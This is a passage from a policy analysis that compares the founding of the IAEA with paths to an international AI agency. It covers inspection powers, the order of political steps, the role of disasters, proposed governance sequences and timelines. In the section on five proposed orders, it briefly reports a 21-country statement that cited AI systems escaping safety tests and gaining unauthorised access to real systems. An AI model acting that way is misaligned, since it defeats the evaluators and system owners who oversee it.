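Both governments have since changed the emphasis of this work. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the end of that year the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became a network for AI "measurement, evaluation and science". The testing continued, but the new names suggest that some members do not want anyone to mistake the network for a regulator.

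### Who can inspect an AI model or a chip

The European Union has the strongest legal power to examine frontier models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold common in American proposals.

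Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

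The EU's AI Office cannot demand to see a model that a company has never offered in the EU, and the AI Act exempts military systems. Europe has few frontier developers, and most of the companies the Office oversees are American, so using its full powers would bring it into conflict with the US government as well as the company.

China's regulators can also inspect generative AI services that are open to the Chinese public, under rules in force since August 2023. Companies must explain their training data and algorithms on request. The rules were written largely to regulate content, including political content, but a regulator could use the same access to look for dangerous abilities. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

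American federal law has no equivalent. The government tests new models before release under agreements with the companies. It can still put great pressure on a company through its power over exports, as it did with Anthropic in June. It can block a model's sale abroad, but that is a poor way to find out whether the model is safe.

California and New York have partly filled the gap. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. The public learns more about how companies behave under both laws, but officials rely on what the companies report. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation,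 which is very little for one that spends billions on computing.

| Body | What it can examine | Can the company or government refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Research and information that others choose to share | Yes |
| WAICO | No inspection power reported | Not applicable |
| US-China dialogue | Only what each government tells the other | Yes |
| Network of safety institutes | Models that companies provide | Yes |
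| California and New York | Safety plans and incident reports | No, but the states rely on what companies report |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models on the European market | No, on pain of a fine |
| Chinese regulators | AI services open to the public in China | No |
| US Commerce Department | Exported chips, at the buyer's site | Yes, but the buyer may lose access to American goods |

The checks in the last row are the closest equivalent to an IAEA safeguards visit. American export officers travel abroad to check that sensitive goods, which can include AI chips, are where the buyer said they would be. In China, the commerce ministry must arrange these visits, so the two governments already have some experience of letting one side's officials inspect hardware in the other's country. But the visits cover only goods that the United States has agreed to sell, and there may be fewer AI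 chips to check. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own.

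## Which political steps an AI agency might need, and in what order

The table divides the nuclear history into eleven political steps, from the first American law on atomic energy to the NPT. It lists each step beside its nearest AI counterpart, with a judgement of how much the step contributed to the founding of the IAEA in 1957.

| Step | Nuclear case | AI counterpart in December 2026 | Part in founding the IAEA |
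|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic control law | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, rewritten in 1954 | Partly in place: laws in the EU, China and some US states, but no US federal law | The 1946 law merely came earlier; the 1954 law was necessary |
| Loss of monopoly | Soviet bomb, August 1949 | Partly: China has strong models, but the United States still counts on its lead | Probably necessary |
| Limited offer by the leading power's head of government | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | Missing | Necessary |
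| Private talks with the rival | American and Soviet notes, 1954–55 | Begun: the US-China dialogue | Helpful |
| Readiness to proceed without the rival | American warning, by July 1954 | Partly: each side is building a group of its own | Probably necessary for Soviet membership |
| Small drafting group | Eight states in 1954–55, twelve in 1956 | Missing | Helpful |
| Scientific conference | Geneva, August 1955 | In place in another form: the UN Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* | Helpful |
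| Universal negotiation | New York, autumn 1956 | A forum without a text: the UN's Global Dialogue | Helpful |
| Ratification by the main powers | July 1957 | Missing | Necessary |
| Inspection | First rules in 1961, first visit in 1962 | National and EU powers only | None; it came later |
| Treaty obligations | NPT, in force March 1970 | Missing | None; they came later |

Governments have not taken the political steps on AI in the order they took them on nuclear energy. They already have a scientific panel and a forum open to every country, which correspond to the steps of 1955 and 1956, but they have skipped much of what came before those steps. No government that leads in AI has made an offer, and nobody is drafting an agreement that both the United States and China might sign. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), Washington planned to lobby the G20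 against new oversight bodies.

### What changed between 1946 and 1953

A step that came before the agency may not have helped create it. Comparison with the failure of 1946 helps show which steps mattered, because anything already present then cannot have been enough by itself. The comparison is rough, since by December 1953 the Soviet Union had a bomb, Stalin was dead, the American proposal was far smaller and more countries wanted reactors. Where the comparison leaves several explanations open, the best guide is what the participants said and did soon afterwards.

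The loss of the American monopoly was probably necessary, but only because it convinced an American president that a lead in weapons was not enough to protect the country. It ended the bargain at the centre of the Baruch Plan, and by 1953 Eisenhower had stopped relying on such a lead and made a proposal that left everyone's weapons programmes alone. The Soviet Union also had less to fear from an international agency once it had its own bomb.

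American officials have not reached that conclusion about AI. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" with its own chips, according to AsiaOne. He may be right, but General Groves was just as confident in 1946 that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

The modest size of Eisenhower's offer is the most plausible reason it succeeded. In 1946 Moscow refused to let an international authority own or manage its nuclear plants, but ten years later it accepted an IAEA Statute that required almost nothing of members. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich draws the general lesson that governments adopted the controls they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

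The offer also had to come from Washington, which had the uranium. For AI, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has come closest to making such an offer. On 30 November 2026 he warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists the compact's main demands as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

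The compact is limited, as Eisenhower's offer was, but Britain cannot open American or Chinese laboratories to anyone. When Britain wrote the first full draft of the IAEA's Statute in December 1954, it was filling in the details of an American offer. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

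The 1946 Act was an obstacle to sharing, and the 1954 Act removed it. Eisenhower signed the 1954 Act almost nine months after offering to share in his speech, and the treaty came later. Britain is also starting with international agreement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards abroad before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. The nuclear case suggests that this is a reasonable way to start, but it doesn't show that the law can wait until a treaty exists. Companies own the leading AI models, so foreign inspectors would need a legal right to enter their premises.

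### What brought the Soviet Union in

Private talks alone achieved little, since Moscow made its main concessions only when other countries were about to act without it. The diplomatic notes still helped, because the Americans used them to warn Moscow that the others would go ahead and to assure it that it could join at any time.

The warning was credible because an agency without the Soviet Union could still have supplied and inspected reactors in much of the world. An AI agency without China could set standards for its members' companies but could not tell members what Chinese laboratories were doing. One without the United States would not cover most of the companies at the frontier. Neither government would therefore lose much by staying out, unless the agency controlled something that government needed. For China, that would most obviously be advanced chips, as in Belfield's chip treaty.

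China's new AI organisation in Shanghai may have put similar pressure on the United States.

A small drafting group helped but cannot have been enough, since the UN commission that failed in 1946 also had only twelve members. The twelve governments that met in Washington in 1956 had two advantages over it. They started from a draft by eight countries that mostly agreed with each other, and the Soviet Union had already decided to take part.

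Scientific cooperation seems to have helped only once governments had political reasons to agree. In 1946, a committee of scientists found no technical obstacle to control, but this changed nobody's policy. The Soviet Union offered to join the IAEA three weeks before the Geneva conference of August 1955 opened, so the conference cannot explain the offer. The conference may have made the Soviet government readier to accept the eight-state draft in October, and it certainly increased other countries' interest in reactors.

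The agency could have existed without the conference of 82 states, since the eight had planned to start it once eight states ratified. But it would have been a Western body, and India might well have stayed out. Ratification by the main powers was legally required, and it was also necessary in practice, because an agency with the Soviet Union as its only leading nuclear state would have had very little American or British uranium to offer.

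Demand for nuclear reactors may have mattered as much as any of these steps, though no government planned it. By 1955 dozens of countries wanted reactors, which gave them a reason to join the agency and gave the two superpowers a reason to compete for influence inside it. Many countries now want better access to AI, so an AI agency could probably count on similar interest.

### Would it take a disaster?

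Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The nuclear history only partly supports this argument.

Hiroshima made officials in Washington consider international ownership of nuclear plants, but it also made Stalin determined to have a bomb. Röhrlich calls it too simple to think that the shock convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and adds that several leading figures of the time did not believe they could stop it.

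A second nuclear disaster came during the talks on the agency. On 1 March 1954 an American thermonuclear test at Bikini exploded with more than twice the expected force, and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 crew members fell ill and one died. The accident caused protests around the world, but eight weeks later Molotov was still demanding a pledge before any talks on peaceful uses.

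Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but it probably did more to advance inspection than either event, because it frightened both superpowers at the same time.

Governments responded much faster to Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later they adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it took effect that October. They could move quickly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on the subject the year before, and because a duty to report accidents is much easier to accept than inspections. In 1945 there was no agency or draft to build on, and the United States went on to ask for far more than a duty to report accidents.

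A disaster therefore seems most useful when governments already have a modest proposal to consider. The incident channel between the United States and China might develop this way, since it resembles the 1986 convention. In November, Bessent told an American audience that the two countries were still setting it up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The kind of disaster would matter too. A government that used AI to cripple an enemy's banks would show its rivals how useful such a weapon is, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in 1945, and they might hurry to build their own. An accident in which a company lost control of its system would give governments a stronger reason to create an agency, because no government stands to gain from one.

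### Five orders proposed for AI

People who want international control of AI disagree about what should come first.

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, called for mandatory tests before companies release frontier models. They also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They cited AI systems that had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check.

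The best evidence for putting inspection first comes from agreements that lacked it. India received the CIRUS reactor in return for a promise, without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors either, and Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

The IAEA's founders attracted members with the promise of reactors years before they had any inspection rules. Their bargain worked because the countries that received help were the ones that accepted inspectors. With AI, inspection matters most in the United States and China, which would also supply most of the benefits, so those benefits cannot be their reward for admitting inspectors. Each could instead gain reliable knowledge of what the other is doing. For these two, verification would have to come early, while other countries could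 receive benefits from the start. Neither the United States nor China signed the September statement, nor did Britain, France, Japan or India.

A treaty could also come before an agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues for an "NPT+", which would limit how many states have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits. The IAEA's history supports this order, since the agency had very little to inspect in its early years and the NPT later gave it most of its work. The risk is that states agree the treaty but never create the agency, as happened with biological weapons.

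The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided both problems by creating the obligations and the inspectors together. It took effect a little over four years after it opened for signature in January 1993, but diplomats had been negotiating it since the early 1980s. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the convention's inspectorate, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so again with AI.

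O'Keefe, Belfield and OpenAI's leaders would begin with a group led by the United States. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a five-phase plan that includes a joint project by the United States and its allies to build frontier AI and ends with "agreements with adversaries". Parts of such a group already exist. In 2026 the Netherlands, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is based, joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI and chips (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). The G7 countries have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

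In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2026) argues that the European Union should take the lead instead. The proposed organisation would deal only with frontier risks and would give companies, researchers and civil society equal representation with states. The narrow mandate should make agreement easier, but the EU has few frontier developers.

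Allies can agree faster than rivals, and the eight-state draft of 1955 is a precedent for starting with them. But the eight sent their draft to 84 states as soon as it was ready, and within two months the United States had invited the Soviet Union to help revise it. A group that restricts exports to China and leaves talks with China until last would be following the precedent of starting with allies without bringing in the main rival early, as the Americans did.

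A-Baki, the candidate for UN Secretary-General, thinks that the United States and China have to agree with each other. The closest precedent for a deal between two rivals is START, the series of treaties that reduced American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Inspectors from each country visited the other's missile sites, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus, without an international agency. Two governments can agree on a text more easily than eighty, and the United States and China have authority over most frontier AI companies.

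However, such a deal depends on a single relationship. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and no third party could continue them. The American-Chinese relationship does not look ready for inspections. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is pessimistic. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

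The UN's advisers recommended starting with a scientific panel and put off the decision on an agency. Wasil also thinks governments need to build a consensus about the risks now, because there may later be "a window" in which the major powers seriously consider an agreement. Belfield's path to an agency also begins with evidence, with national institutes testing new models and sharing their methods. Governments would then agree on standards at AI summits, and compliance monitoring and trial inspections would start only after that. He suggests giving the summits a permanent secretariat to follow up on governments' promises.

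Climate policy followed this order. Governments set up a scientific panel in 1988, and a framework treaty without binding limits on emissions took effect in 1994. A panel can narrow disagreements about facts without settling who should give something up. Guterres's successor will nominate future members of the UN's AI panel, which gives some weight to the argument in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) that the choice of the next Secretary-General is critical.

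Governments could combine several of these orders. Between the summer of 1954 and the summer of 1955, the United States was exchanging private notes with Moscow, drafting a treaty with other uranium producers and nuclear powers, and helping to plan a scientific conference. Today, the US-China dialogue and the work of the UN Panel could similarly continue while a small group drafts terms that both countries could sign. Britain or some of the 21 governments could start the draft before Washington joins, but they would need its participation to finish.

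### The nuclear timetable, starting in January 2027

Suppose the head of a leading AI power made an offer like Eisenhower's on 1 January 2027, and governments then moved at the same pace as they did after his speech.

| Nuclear event | Time after Eisenhower's speech | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union drops its demand for a pledge | Almost 1 year | December 2027 |
| The eight-state draft goes out to other governments | 1 year 8 months | September 2028 |
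| The New York conference approves the Statute | 2 years 10 months | November 2029 |
| The Statute enters into force | 3 years 8 months | August 2030 |
| The Board adopts the first safeguards rules | 7 years 2 months | Early 2034 |
| The NPT opens for signature | 14 years 7 months | July 2041 |
| The NPT enters into force | 16 years 3 months | March 2043 |

Some forecasters expect AI to develop much faster than this. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If governments followed the nuclear timetable, they would only just have finished arguing about preconditions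 by then.

The forecasting group Sentinel is slightly more cautious. It has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). An agency founded in August 2030 would have been just in time for the old date, but by the new date a small group would still be working on the first draft.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, gives a much slower forecast. It surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. If that happened in 2047, even the equivalent of the NPT would come four years before then. But the researchers answered in 2023, before most of the recent progress, so it would be unwise to plan on their date.

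An AI agency founded after superhuman AI is built could still be useful, as the IAEA was when it began work twelve years after Hiroshima. By then, the IAEA's main task was to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. A late AI agency could similarly limit the spread of superhuman AI, but it would have missed the chance to make the first such systems safer.

### What could shorten the path

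Most of the time between Eisenhower's speech and the Statute's entry into force was spent waiting for governments to decide. The Soviet Union took about 12 months to drop its precondition. The eight-state draft took another 9 months, the wider negotiations 14 months, and ratification 9 months. The twelve-nation meeting and the New York conference together lasted only about 12 weeks.

An AI negotiation could be shorter because the United States and China already have a dialogue and researchers have already worked out detailed proposals. If private talks took 3 months, drafting 3, a general conference 4 and ratification 6, the agency would start in May 2028, more than two years ahead of the nuclear pace but still after the AI Futures Project's date. These figures are optimistic because the American government currently opposes any such body.

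A smaller agreement could be much quicker. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced talks on a nuclear test ban and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text in eleven days that July, and the treaty took effect on 10 October, four months after the speech. At that pace, an offer made on 1 January 2027 would lead to a treaty in force by 1 May.

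The three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, however, and they succeeded by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. They could detect the other tests with their own instruments, so they did not need to let in inspectors. A first AI agreement could likewise cover only what each side can already observe, such as the construction of very large data centres. Such an agreement would not show what the computers were doing, but it could take effect while negotiators worked on the rest.

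Inspectors can also start quickly if their organisation already exists. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the first inspectors arrived on 1 October, 41 days after the attack. The speed had a drawback, because Syria did not declare everything it had. But the inspectors would not have been there if governments had first had to create an inspectorate. This is a good reason to train AI inspectors and agree on testing methods before there is a treaty to enforce. The network of safety institutes could do much of that work.

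American ratification could also cause delay. A treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, but Congress can also approve an agreement by an ordinary vote of both houses, as the 1954 Act allowed for the IAEA. A president can sometimes act without either vote. This is the fastest method but the least secure, because the next president can withdraw from the agreement, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal.

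Governments could also gain time by slowing AI development, as OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will do with some of their own work. A temporary limit on the largest training runs, agreed between the United States and China, might do more to close the gap than any improvement in treaty procedure. It would also be a much bigger request than any Eisenhower made of the Soviet Union in 1953, because the Soviet Union and the United States could both join his plan and keep building bombs.
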